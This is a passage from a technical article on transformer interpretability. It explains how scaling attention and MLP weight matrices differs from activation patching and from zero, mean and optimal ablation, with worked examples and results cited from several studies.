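The second and fourth terms are the same for every token the head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The third term differs between tokens, and scaling $W_Q$ doesn't change it. At $\lambda = 0$ the head therefore attends according to $b_Q k^{\top}$, which favors certain tokens regardless of the query, rather than attending uniformly. (Many recent models use rotary embedding, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys. The rotation doesn't change the factor $\lambda$, but it makes the second and fourth terms depend on distance, so they no longer cancel.) Halving $W_Q$ may have very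 little effect on an attention-sink head whose scores come mostly from biases, but that wouldn't be evidence that the head's attention pattern is unimportant.

Engineers also scale query and key matrices outside interpretability, to keep training stable. Attention scores can grow large enough to destabilise training, and a method called QK-Clip shrinks the matrices when that happens. *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a driving system, applies QK-Clip when a head's largest score exceeds 1,000. It multiplies the query and key matrices each by the square root of the factor needed to bring that score down to 1,000. If the largest score were 1,600, for example, the scores would need a factor of 0.625, so each matrix would be multiplied by $\sqrt{0.625}$, or about 0.79. The value matrix is left unchanged to avoid directly rescaling what the head copies.

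### The matrices of an MLP

The output matrix of an MLP works like $W_O$, so multiplying neuron $u$'s output weights $w_{\text{out},u}$ by $\lambda$ has the same effect as multiplying its activation by $\lambda$. The input matrix comes before the nonlinear function $g$. Multiplying the neuron's input weights and bias by $\lambda$ changes its activation from $g(z)$ to $g(\lambda z)$, where $z$ is the original input to $g$, so the effect on the activation depends on $g$.

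ReLU, which returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, satisfies $g(\lambda z) = \lambda g(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$, so scaling a ReLU neuron's input by a positive factor has the same effect as scaling its output by that factor. A negative factor has different effects on the two sides, because on the input side it switches the neuron on for exactly the inputs that used to leave it off. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU equal to $z$ times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. SiLU, also called Swish, is $z/(1+e^{-z})$ and has a similar shape. Neither has the ReLU property, so Kim leaves the GELU input and output matrices off the list of exact symmetry pairs. The next table shows what happens to the activation when the input weights are halved.

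| $z$ before the edit | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 → 1.50 | 3.00 → 1.40 | 2.86 → 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.00 → 0.50 | 0.84 → 0.35 | 0.73 → 0.31 |
| −1 | 0 → 0 | −0.16 → −0.15 | −0.27 → −0.19 |
| −2 | 0 → 0 | −0.05 → −0.16 | −0.24 → −0.27 |

For clearly positive inputs, halving a GELU neuron's input weights roughly halves its activation. At an input of −2, it more than triples the activation, because GELU is flat far below zero and the edit moves the neuron out of the flat region. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, $g(\lambda z)$ approaches $\lambda z/2$ for both GELU and SiLU, so the neuron becomes a weak linear unit that responds to negative inputs as strongly as to positive ones. Its activations are smaller overall, but it no longer responds selectively to the same inputs. At $\lambda = 0$, the activation is zero if the input bias was scaled as well; otherwise it stays constant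 at $g(b)$.

Llama-style models replace the two-matrix MLP with SwiGLU, which has three matrices. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for a typical model of this kind. With row vectors it reads

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \left[\mathrm{SiLU}(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot x W_{\text{up}}\right] W_{\text{down}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The up matrix appears linearly, so scaling it is equivalent to scaling the down matrix and to output scaling. The gate matrix passes through SiLU and behaves as in the last column of the table. *The novelty exposed* notes that Gemma uses GeGLU, a variant with GELU in the gate, and the same division between up and gate applies there.

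The statement "we scaled the component by 0.5" therefore does not fully describe an experiment. Halving all three SwiGLU matrices leaves a neuron with about 11% of its original output where the gate's input was 1, and about 28% where it was −2. Halving all four matrices of an attention head without biases quarters both its attention scores and the vectors it copies from each position. The safest way to make the stated factor match the change in a component's output is to scale only $W_O$ in a head, or only the output or down matrix in an MLP.

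### Architectures that cancel the factor

Some recent architectures undo part of the scaling. Query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, divides each query and key by its own root mean square (RMS) before the two are compared. Developers add it mainly to keep training stable. The formula, which Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, give for queries and keys alike, is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)}\,\gamma^{Q}$$

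where $\gamma^{Q}$ is a learned gain. Multiplying $q$ by a positive $\lambda$ multiplies its RMS by $\lambda$ too, and the factor cancels. The Qwen3 report says that the model uses QK-norm, and so does the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). In Qwen3, which normalises each head separately, halving a head's query matrix has essentially no effect on its attention.

The cancellation fails only when $\lambda$ is very close to zero, because implementations add a small constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) uses 10⁻⁶. With this value, a query whose RMS was originally 1 keeps 99.5% of its normalised size at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 71% at $\lambda = 0.001$. At exactly zero, the query is zero and the head averages over all positions. An experimenter who lowered $\lambda$ from 1 in steps of 0.1 would see no change until the last step and then an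 abrupt one, which could easily be mistaken for a threshold in the head's role.

To change how sharply such a head attends, we have to scale the gain $\gamma^{Q}$ or $\gamma^{K}$ instead. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes the product of the two gains as an attention temperature, but its own model normalises queries and keys without learned gains, so we would have to edit the activations or the scores. Bertsch and colleagues describe gains learned separately for each head. In an implementation where the heads of a layer share one gain vector, scaling it would affect every head in that layer.

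Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 apply QK-norm to the queries of a whole layer at once, before splitting them into heads. Scaling the layer's entire query matrix still cancels, but scaling one head's share does not. If that head accounts for a fraction $p$ of the layer's total squared query size, its normalised queries change by the first of these factors and everyone else's by the second:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1 - p + \lambda^2 p}} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - p + \lambda^2 p}}$$

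With 32 heads of equal size and $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen head's queries shrink to 0.506 times their original size and the other heads' queries grow by 1.2%, which is small enough to ignore in most experiments. If the chosen head instead accounts for half of the total squared query size, its queries shrink to 0.63 times their original size and the other heads' queries grow to 1.26 times theirs. The attention scores of every other head in the layer then grow in magnitude by about a quarter, which sharpens their attention.

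Normalisation after the attention block causes the same problem for $W_O$. Most models normalise only the copy of the stream that enters a block. *The novelty exposed* reports that OLMo 2 normalises the block's output instead. Gemma 4 normalises both the input and the output. Both models sum the heads' outputs and divide the sum by its RMS before adding it to the stream. Halving the whole block's output matrix therefore changes nothing, while halving one head's part changes the heads' proportions in the normalised sum but not its overall size. If the head's output is at right angles to the sum of the others, the two factors above apply again, with $p$ now the head's share of the squared output. In that case, removing a head that supplies half the squared output makes the remaining heads' contribution 41% larger.

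The three-way equality for $W_O$ still holds, because all three of its quantities come before the normalisation. But the stream no longer receives $\lambda$ times the head's contribution, and multiplying the block's output after the normalisation is a different experiment. The only stored parameter that scales the block's final contribution is the gain of the output normalisation, which acts on all heads together. The original Gemma code multiplies by one plus the stored number, so setting the stored number to zero gives a gain of 1.

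Normalisation after the block and QK-norm often occur together. Bertsch and colleagues found that training with normalisation after the block consistently diverged without QK-norm. An experimenter who finds one of these exceptions therefore has reason to check for the other.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) normalises both the combined output of the attention heads before it enters the output matrix and the SwiGLU activations before they enter the down matrix. Scaling the whole value matrix or the whole up matrix therefore has no effect in this model, whereas in a standard transformer it scales the output of the attention or MLP block by the same factor.

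### Matrices that serve several heads

Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, while each head keeps its own query and output matrices. Bertsch and colleagues give 32 query heads with 8 key-value heads as a typical arrangement. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports 48 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so six heads share each key matrix and each value matrix. Scaling one value matrix changes what all six heads copy. Scaling one key matrix would change the attention of all six in a model without QK-norm, but IQuest-Q1 has QK-norm, which cancels a positive factor if it normalises each head separately. An experiment on a single head therefore has to scale $W_Q$ or $W_O$. Kim shows that the rescaling in the symmetry pairs also has one free factor per group rather than one per head.

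*Motif 3* (2026) reports this problem in early training experiments with QK-Clip. Several query heads shared a key matrix, so each time one head's scores had to be reduced, the correction also scaled down the shared key weights. These weights shrank faster than training could restore them and drifted towards zero. The solution was to split the required factor $\gamma$ unevenly, multiplying the query rows by $\gamma^{1-r}$ and the key rows by $\gamma^{r}$. The scores are still scaled by $\gamma$, but the shared matrix takes less of the reduction.

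All but the two smallest Gemma 4 models reuse the keys as values in their global attention layers, which can attend to the whole text. Without QK-norm, scaling the key matrix in such a layer would change both the attention pattern and the content that the head copies. With QK-norm, the effect depends on whether the values branch off before or after the normalisation. If they branch off before it, the scaling factor cancels in the scores but remains in the values, so scaling the key matrix would act like scaling a value matrix. If they branch off after it, the factor cancels in both. The two smallest models instead share cached keys and values between layers, so one matrix can influence attention in several layers.

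Latent attention compresses each token into a short vector and expands that vector into keys and values for all the heads. In *GQLA* (2026), a single matrix produces the short vector. Scaling this matrix by $\lambda$ scales every value in the layer and one part of every key. The other part of the key, which encodes position, comes from a separate matrix and stays the same. Each attention score becomes $\lambda s^{C} + s^{R}$, where $s^{C}$ is the part based on content and $s^{R}$ is the part based on position. A small $\lambda$ therefore shifts every head in the layer towards attending by position and shrinks what it copies.

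### Every position and every input

A weight edit acts at every position, so halving $W_O$ in L9H9 to study the prediction after "to" also halves what the head adds at "store", "gave" and every other token. Later heads that attend to those tokens use altered keys and values, which contributes to the measured change at "to". An activation edit would have to halve the head's output at all 14 positions to produce the same result, and no scaling of $W_O$ can reproduce an edit at "to" alone.

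Query edits change how each position distributes its attention over the text so far. Key edits change how much attention each position receives from later ones, and value edits change what the head copies from it. An activation edit can target a single token. For example, halving only the value vector at "Mary" halves what the head copies from that token without changing what it copies from the others, whereas halving $W_V$ halves what it copies from every token.

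The edit also changes the model's behaviour on every prompt. The clean and corrupted prompts both have new logit differences, so the experimenter has to measure both again before using the gap between them to calculate recovery.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. They contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few. IQuest-Q1 has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. If routing were even, scaling one expert would directly affect about 3% of tokens in that layer. Other tokens could still change indirectly, since later layers attend to the affected tokens.

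An experimenter can limit a weight edit to certain inputs by loading the scaled matrix for those inputs and restoring the original afterwards. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the experimenter switches to the scaled matrix partway through a text without clearing that store, new tokens pass through the scaled matrix but attend to keys and values computed with the original one.

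## Why patching and scaling give different answers for the same component

Scaling a head's output matrix replaces the vector the head adds to the residual stream with a multiple of itself. Patching replaces it with the vector the head added on another prompt. Everything downstream recomputes in the same way after either change, so any difference between the results must come from the vectors the two methods insert or the token positions where they insert them.

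### Contrast and level

Khemais derives the effect of the inserted value for a simplified network. Each component adds a fixed direction $v_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by a number $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input. A linear function then turns the stream into a score, as the unembedding does for the logit difference if we ignore the final normalisation:

$$s(x) = c(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

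Here $\beta_i$ is the change in the score per unit of $v_i$, and $c(x)$ is the contribution from the rest of the network. (A real head can write in many directions, but the same argument applies to the sum of their effects on the score, which is one number per input.) If we replace component $i$'s value in the receiver run with some number $r$ and leave the rest alone, the score changes by $\beta_i(r - \alpha_i^{\text{rec}})$. The usual interventions differ only in the value of $r$.

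| Intervention | Inserted value $r$ | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | $\alpha_i^{\text{don}}$ | $\beta_i(\alpha_i^{\text{don}} - \alpha_i^{\text{rec}})$ |
| Zero ablation | $0$ | $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i^{\text{rec}}$ |
| Scaling by $\lambda$ | $\lambda\,\alpha_i^{\text{rec}}$ | $(\lambda - 1)\,\beta_i\,\alpha_i^{\text{rec}}$ |
| Mean ablation | $\bar{\alpha}_i$ | $\beta_i(\bar{\alpha}_i - \alpha_i^{\text{rec}})$ |

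Patching measures a component's contrast, the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, whereas zeroing and scaling measure its level, the whole contribution on one input. Mean ablation, like patching, measures a contrast, but with the component's average. Theorem 2 in Khemais's paper gives the formulas for patching and zero ablation. It doesn't cover scaling or mean ablation, but their formulas follow directly by the same substitution.

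Suppose a component contributes 5 to the score on the donor prompt and 4 on the receiver prompt. Patching it from donor to receiver raises the receiver's score by 1, zeroing it lowers the score by 4, and doubling it raises the score by 4. The next table compares this component with four others.

| Contribution on donor | Contribution on receiver | Patch | Zero | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | +1 | −4 | +4 |
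| 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| −4 | 4 | −8 | −4 | +4 |
| 5 | 0 | +5 | 0 | 0 |

Scaling gives the same result for every component that contributes 4 on the receiver, even though one of them is constant across the two prompts and another reverses its sign. Patching the constant component has no effect. Scaling can't detect the component that contributes 0 on the receiver, because multiplying 0 by any $\lambda$ gives 0, but the same edit on the donor prompt would detect it.

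In this simplified network, the effect of patching minus the effect of zeroing always equals the component's contribution on the donor prompt. For the component that contributes 5 on the donor and 4 on the receiver, that is 1 − (−4) = 5. Zeroing alone also gives the contrast, since zeroing the component lowers the score by 5 on the donor prompt and by 4 on the receiver prompt, a difference of 1. Patching in both directions gives only +1 and −1, which would be the same if the contributions were 1 and 0. If the network really were additive, two zero ablations would give strictly more information than two patches.

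Real networks aren't additive, but the same distinction holds for small changes. Let $h$ be a component's output vector, and let $g$ be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output in the receiver run, including the component's influence through later layers. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch as $(h^{\text{don}} - h^{\text{rec}})^{\top} g$, which is a contrast between the donor and receiver outputs. Scaling the component by $\lambda$ changes the logit difference at a rate of $(h^{\text{rec}})^{\top} g$ at $\lambda = 1$, which is a level because it depends only on the receiver run. Michel, Levy and Neubig ranked heads by level in their early work, which measured each head's sensitivity to a mask.

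### When the two agree

Patching and scaling insert the same vector when the donor output is a multiple of the receiver output and $\lambda$ is that multiple. If a component contributes 5 on the donor prompt and 4 on the receiver prompt, $\lambda$ must be 1.25. If the same component contributes 5 and 2 on another pair of prompts, $\lambda$ must be 2.5, so no single value of $\lambda$ can match the patches for both pairs.

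If a score depends linearly on only one number from the component, some $\lambda$ reproduces the patch's effect on that score, provided that the receiver's contribution isn't zero. Later layers of a transformer depend on many directions in the component's output, so scaling can match the patch only if the two output vectors are parallel. A name-mover head usually fails this condition. On the original prompt it adds a vector that raises the logit of "Mary", and on the prompt with the names exchanged it adds one that raises the logit of "John". Multiplying the "Mary" vector by a number can strengthen, weaken or reverse it, but can't in general turn it into the "John" vector.

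A weight edit must also use the same $\lambda$ at every token. In the John and Mary prompts, the two runs are identical up to the second name, so patching leaves the head's output at those early tokens unchanged. Scaling by any factor other than 1 changes that output, unless it is zero. Scaling the output only at "to" avoids this problem.

Patching a component is the same as scaling it by $\lambda = 0$ when its activation on the donor prompt is zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron responds to "Colosseum" and is off for "Louvre". Copying its activation from the Louvre run inserts a zero, which is what zero ablation does. In general, the two methods agree best for components that are inactive on the donor prompt and disagree most for components with a large output on every prompt.

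### Changing the answer, and the role of redundancy

Experimenters often test whether an intervention changes the model's answer, not how much it changes the score. Khemais shows in a corollary to Theorem 2 that patching and zeroing can then give opposite results for every component in a group. Suppose $n$ components each contribute +1 on the donor and −½ on the receiver, a constant brings the receiver's score to −1, and the sign of the score determines the answer. Patching any one component raises the receiver's score to +½ and changes the answer, while zeroing it raises the score only to −½ and leaves the answer the same.

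Patching any one component adds 1½ to the receiver's score, which becomes +½, so the answer flips. Zeroing any one adds only ½, and the score of −½ still gives the old answer. By the extension to scaling, the new score is

$$-1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

which is positive only if $\lambda$ is below −1. Halving, zeroing and doubling the component all leave the answer unchanged. At $\lambda = -2$, scaling inserts exactly the donor's value and so reproduces the patch. Someone who ran only the patches would conclude that each component controls the answer, and someone who tried only factors between 0 and 2 would conclude that none does.

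Khemais states this result for two or more components and attributes it to redundancy, since each component carries enough contrast to flip the answer by itself. That explanation seems incomplete to me because $n$ doesn't appear in the arithmetic. With a single component, the constant becomes −½, the donor's score is +½ and the receiver's remains −1. Patching still flips the receiver's answer and zeroing still doesn't, so the difference between contrast and level is enough to explain the result without redundancy.

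Redundancy matters when we intervene on the donor prompt instead.

| Number of components | Donor score | After zeroing one | After inserting one receiver value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | −½ | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| 3 | 3½ | 2½ | 2 |

Patching or zeroing a component breaks the donor's answer if it is the only one supporting that answer, but not if there are others, because they keep the score positive. With redundancy, as in the OR circuit, a component can therefore restore an answer even though removing it doesn't break the answer. This affects patching and zeroing alike. A common comparison copies a clean activation into a corrupted run and then zeroes the same component in the clean run. This changes both the inserted value and the direction of the test, so a disagreement could come from either. Noising and zeroing the component in the same clean run would isolate the effect of the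 inserted value.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) gives an example in which redundancy alone is the more likely cause. A classifier uses 9,216 neurons of BERT, an older language model, to detect machine-written text. A selected set of these neurons passed a patching test of sufficiency, yet replacing them with their averages (mean ablation) hardly affected accuracy for five of the six text generators. Accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points from 97.2% for one of those five, MPT, and by 1.06 points for the sixth generator. Mean ablation measures a contrast, as patching does, so the distinction between contrast and level can't explain this result. Redundancy could, because the classifier still had thousands of correlated neurons to use.

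In a full network, later components can also partly compensate for a removed component, which is called self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) argues that scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish these backups, which are dormant until the removal, from irrelevant components.

### Evidence from trained networks

Khemais looked for the same disagreement in small four-layer transformers trained to look up a value by its key. Each prompt lists three key-value pairs, then a marker and a final token. The final token is the key itself if the marker is A, or a substitute under a fixed code if the marker is B, in which case the network has to decode it before the lookup. In one network, the search for components that switch the model between the two formats found only the first-layer MLP. Copying its output from a donor prompt into a receiver prompt gave a median recovery of 1.043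 over 20 pairs and changed the top answer in 85% of cases. When the same MLP's weights were edited instead, the network still answered 57% of receiver prompts correctly.

The contrast between 85% and 57% is less stark than it looks. Khemais analysed only networks with at least 95% accuracy on both formats, so a fall to 57% is a large loss. Nearly all the wrong answers were the ones the network would give if it took the coded token at face value, and these and the correct answers together made up 99.3% of the total. So the edit left the lookup intact but badly damaged the network's ability to decode the token first. The edit removed at most eight of the 64 directions in the MLP's output, those along which the donor and receiver outputs differed most, so it wasn't a full zero ablation. The MLP's output in the other directions stayed in place, so the result doesn't measure the whole level.

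The case is also weak evidence for redundancy, since the search found only one component. Khemais treats a recovery above 1 as a sign of redundancy, but in the corollary's construction each of the $n$ components supplies an equal share of the gap between donor and receiver, so patching one gives a recovery of $1/n$. In an additive network, recovery exceeds 1 only if the unpatched parts have a combined contrast in the opposite direction. The small transformer could have overshot for that reason, or because later layers responded nonlinearly to the patch.

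*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) reports a larger test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model. For each of five prompt pairs of the John and Mary type, Khemais searched 364 heads and MLPs for up to six that together restored the donor's score when patched. Zeroing the same components in the donor run gave a different effect size from patching on every pair, with gaps between 0.224 and 0.852. This doesn't test Theorem 2 directly, because the theorem concerns one component and an ablation in the receiver run. Khemais describes the results as mixed and notes that the theory doesn't predict how large the gaps should be.

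Another measurement from the same experiment can be checked against a predicted value. If patching a set of components closes a share $R$ of the gap between the two prompts, then in an additive network that set produces a share $R$ of the gap. Zeroing the set on both prompts should therefore leave $1 - R$ of the gap. Khemais reports both $R$ and the gap that remained after zeroing.

| Prompt pair | Recovery under patching | Predicted share of gap left after zeroing | Measured share |
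|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.245 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.037 | 0.224 |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.761 |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.396 |

The additive model is a rough guide on four pairs, with errors of 0.07 to 0.25, but it fails on Anna/Mike. For that pair, patching six heads fully restored the donor's score, but zeroing the same six on both prompts left three quarters of the difference between the prompts. Other parts of the network must have maintained the difference without them. Both experiments estimate the contrast, so the distinction between contrast and level can't alone explain the disagreement.

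Guo, Du and Chen (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Beyond Importance* by patching and zeroing the same component in the same run. They divided GPT-2 small into 24 parts, one attention block and one MLP per layer, and intervened only at the last token. On factual recall, the first-layer MLP ranked first by their patching-based score but ninth by zero ablation. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing this MLP's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th in the model's predictions. On the John and Mary task, by contrast, zeroing this MLP did more damage than patching it.

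Guo and colleagues interpret the difference as one between transporting content and providing a "substrate" for later computation. The distinction between contrast and level explains it more simply. Their method measures effect size as the average squared change in the score. In an additive network with independently chosen donors, this average is twice the variance of the component's contribution for patching, and the variance plus the squared mean for zeroing. So patching has the larger effect when the contribution varies a lot around a small mean, and zeroing does when it is large and steady. The first MLP depends heavily on the current token, so its contribution should vary more across factual prompts, which end in different words such as "by" and "in", than across John and Mary prompts, which end in "to". The reversal is therefore roughly what we would expect.

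Guo and colleagues' control supports this reading. The patching effect fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the donor shared the factual relation with the receiver, but only to 0.172 when it shared the subject instead. Prompts about the same relation tend to have similar wording, including at the end.

The additive account doesn't fit perfectly, however. It implies that patching can have at most twice the average effect of zeroing, but Guo and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.31. Their donors came from prompts with similar scores, which should make the contributions more alike and lower the ratio. Later layers probably explain much of the excess. Holding the late attention blocks and MLPs at their original outputs removed 82% of the patch's effect, so the MLP acts mostly through components that transform its output. Guo and colleagues also found that patching had a larger effect than mean ablation,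 but this adds little evidence because in an additive network the patching average is always twice the mean-ablation average.

### The case for patching as a controlled comparison

Patching is arguably the cleaner experiment. The two prompts differ in one respect, so contributions they share cancel. The inserted value is one the model produced, and the weights stay intact, so the experiment studies the original network. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that register only that the subject is a political leader or that the answer should be a country. Zeroing any of these components could lower the score, and the drop wouldn't show which kind of information the component had supplied.

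Cancellation is exact in the additive model but only approximate in a transformer. For example, if a large vector shared by both prompts doubles the standard deviation of the final stream, normalisation halves every contribution, and a contrast of 1 reaches the logits as ½. The shared vector cancels when the prompts are subtracted, but it still affects the size of the difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure a related dependence, the interaction between a component and whatever else in the network changes with the prompt.

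Most transformers compiled by Tracr, a tool that turns hand-written programs into network weights, show almost no interaction. It was below 10⁻⁵ for every component and input pair in 99 of 129 programs. In trained models, the amount of interaction depends on the prompts. Noising and denoising ranked heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) on subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On a task that requires the model to choose a later year, the correlation in GPT-2 XL was 0.10. With very similar prompts, a patch score therefore depends little on which prompt the rest of the network is processing, but experimenters have to check this.

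Even exact cancellation is an advantage only for some questions. We can ignore a component that favours countries in general when explaining why the model answers "Germany" rather than "America". We can't ignore it when explaining how the model arrives at "Germany" at all, because without it the answer might be a city or a person's name. The component's patch score of zero correctly measures its contribution to the choice between the two countries, but doesn't show whether the model needs it.

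The objection that scaling produces unrealistic values is stronger against zero ablation than against scaling in general. Zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, but scaling by 0.9 keeps the output close to the original, often closer than a donor's output would be. A donor value is realistic by itself, but patching combines it with activations from a different prompt, and the combination may be off-distribution.

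A replacement value taken from another input also affects the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept the components of a circuit and replaced everything outside it. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it came from another input. In an additive network, zeroing the outside components removes their contributions. Resampling also adds the contributions they made on the other input, which can favour a different answer. The 33% figure isn't a more accurate measure of the circuit, though, because zeroing also removes components that opposed the prediction, which can give the correct token a higher logit than it has in the intact model.

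Patching leaves the weights intact, but this makes little difference, because scaling a head's output matrix is equivalent to scaling its output. The main advantage of leaving the weights alone is that patching can target a single token, and output scaling can do that too.

A better argument for patching comes from the biases in models such as GPT-2. Each head adds the constant vector $b_V W_O$ at every token, and the attention block adds its own output bias. We could set the head's value bias to zero and add $b_V W_O$ to the block's bias instead, and the model would still compute the same function. Patching the head would also have the same effect as before, since the constant cancels between donor and receiver. But zeroing the head's output removes the constant in the original model and leaves it in place in the modified one. If the constant contributes 3 to the score and the head's total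 contribution is 4, zeroing the head lowers the score by 4 in the original and by 1 in the modified version. Part of a component's level can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice about which bias holds a constant, while its contrast doesn't.

### What scaling measures better

To know how much the model relies on everything a component adds, we need the level, which patching can't measure. Suppose an engineer plans to remove a head to make a model smaller. A head that contributes 4 on both prompts has a patch score of zero, but removing it takes away 4 on each. Zero is a meaningful reference here because a removed head adds nothing. The ambiguity about constants also becomes a practical choice about whether to remove the constant along with the head.

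Scaling also works without a donor prompt. A suitable second prompt is easy to write for a task such as choosing between two names, but there is no obvious one for testing whether a head matters in ordinary prose, and any choice would miss whatever the two texts share. Scaling the head's output weights makes it possible to measure the head's effect on the loss over many texts without choosing a donor for each. Trying several factors also tests whether the network responds additively. In an additive network, the score changes linearly with $\lambda$, with a slope equal to the component's level, so halving the component should do half the damage of zeroing it. If it doesn't, the result also depends on how the rest of the network responds, and no single factor gives the component's level.

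However, measuring reliance on one component at a time doesn't determine which components to keep. Guo and colleagues kept only the two highest-ranked parts of GPT-2 small on factual recall and zeroed the other 22. With their patching-based ranking, the reduced model chose the correct token 70.0% of the time and kept 78.5% of the original logit difference. With the zero-ablation ranking, the figures were 57.4% and 26.4%. Zero ablation did worse even though the test itself zeroed components. Its ranking came from removing each part while the other 23 were still present, whereas the test removed 22 together.

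## How weight scaling misleads

Scaling a component down can lower the score even if the component wasn't doing anything useful. The drop may come from the unusual value we inserted, from normalisation or from a mistake in the code. Scaling can also make an important component look dispensable, because other components may compensate for its removal.

### Outputs the network never produces

Zeroing a name-mover head has two effects, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. It deletes the information that the answer is "Mary", and it gives later layers a residual stream unlike those they received in training. Spoofing is any harm the replacement value itself causes, either because later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or because the value is inconsistent with the rest of the stream. For example, replacing the head's output with its output on a sentence about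 Alice and Bob deletes the information about "Mary" and also raises the score of "Alice".

Their remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it removes as much information about the prompt as setting the component to zero does. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because zero and the mean are also constants, and a randomly drawn value can't beat the best constant on average. Any extra damage from the other methods must therefore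 come from spoofing.

The next table gives their results for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from activation patching with random-name donor prompts.

| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
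| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and it agrees least with patching. Comparing patching with scaling to zero will therefore show more disagreement than comparing it with mean ablation.

Optimal ablation measures something different from the effect of deletion, though. If a component adds the same vector on every prompt, the best constant is that vector, and the measured damage is zero. That result is right for someone asking what information the component supplies, but it would mislead an engineer who plans to delete the component, because deletion also removes the constant vector. Some of what Li and Janson count as spoofing is damage the engineer needs to measure.

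Scaling a head's output by a factor other than zero deletes no information. If two prompts give different outputs, the scaled outputs also differ, so later layers could in principle recover everything. Any damage from halving or doubling the output therefore comes from the change in its length. A factor of 2 may well give a vector longer than any the head produces on ordinary text, which experimenters can check by recording the lengths of the head's outputs over a dataset. If the scaled output lies outside that range, a fall in the score is weak evidence about what the head normally does.

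### Normalisation changes the other contributions

Scaling one component also changes how strongly the others reach the next layer. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, (3, 4), and the component we scale writes only to the second. Normalising the vector by dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.60, 0.80). If we double the second entry, the vector becomes (3, 8), its length is about 8.54, and normalising gives (0.35, 0.94). After normalisation, the first entry is about 40% smaller than before, and the doubled entry is only 17% larger. If we zero the second entry instead, the first rises from 0.60 to 1.00.

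Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out what this does to the output when the edit affects only the final normalisation. Let $S$ be the divisor in the intact run and $S'$ the divisor after the edit. A head's direct effect, $DE$, is what its output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through later components. The change in that logit is

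$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and we zero a head whose direct effect is 0.5. If the divisor stayed the same, the logit would fall by 0.5. If the edit shrinks the divisor so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.31. At a ratio of 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, so removing a helpful head appears to improve the model.

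Rushing and Nanda found this reversal when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In that model, each layer's attention heads and MLP read the same stream in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the head and could have raised the logit. For another last-layer head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The normalisation's divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. This is probably because several components predict the same token and write in similar directions, so removing one shortens their sum.

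The logit difference is less vulnerable than a single logit because the first term multiplies a smaller number. With a logit difference of 3 instead of a logit of 10, and the same ratio of 1.02, the measured drop is 0.45, much closer to 0.5. A more thorough remedy is to run the edited network with the divisors stored from the intact run. Comparing this run with an ordinary run of the edited network shows how much of the effect came from normalisation. The run with stored divisors is better for explaining what a head contributes in the intact model, and the ordinary run is better for predicting how the edited model will behave.

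### Self-repair

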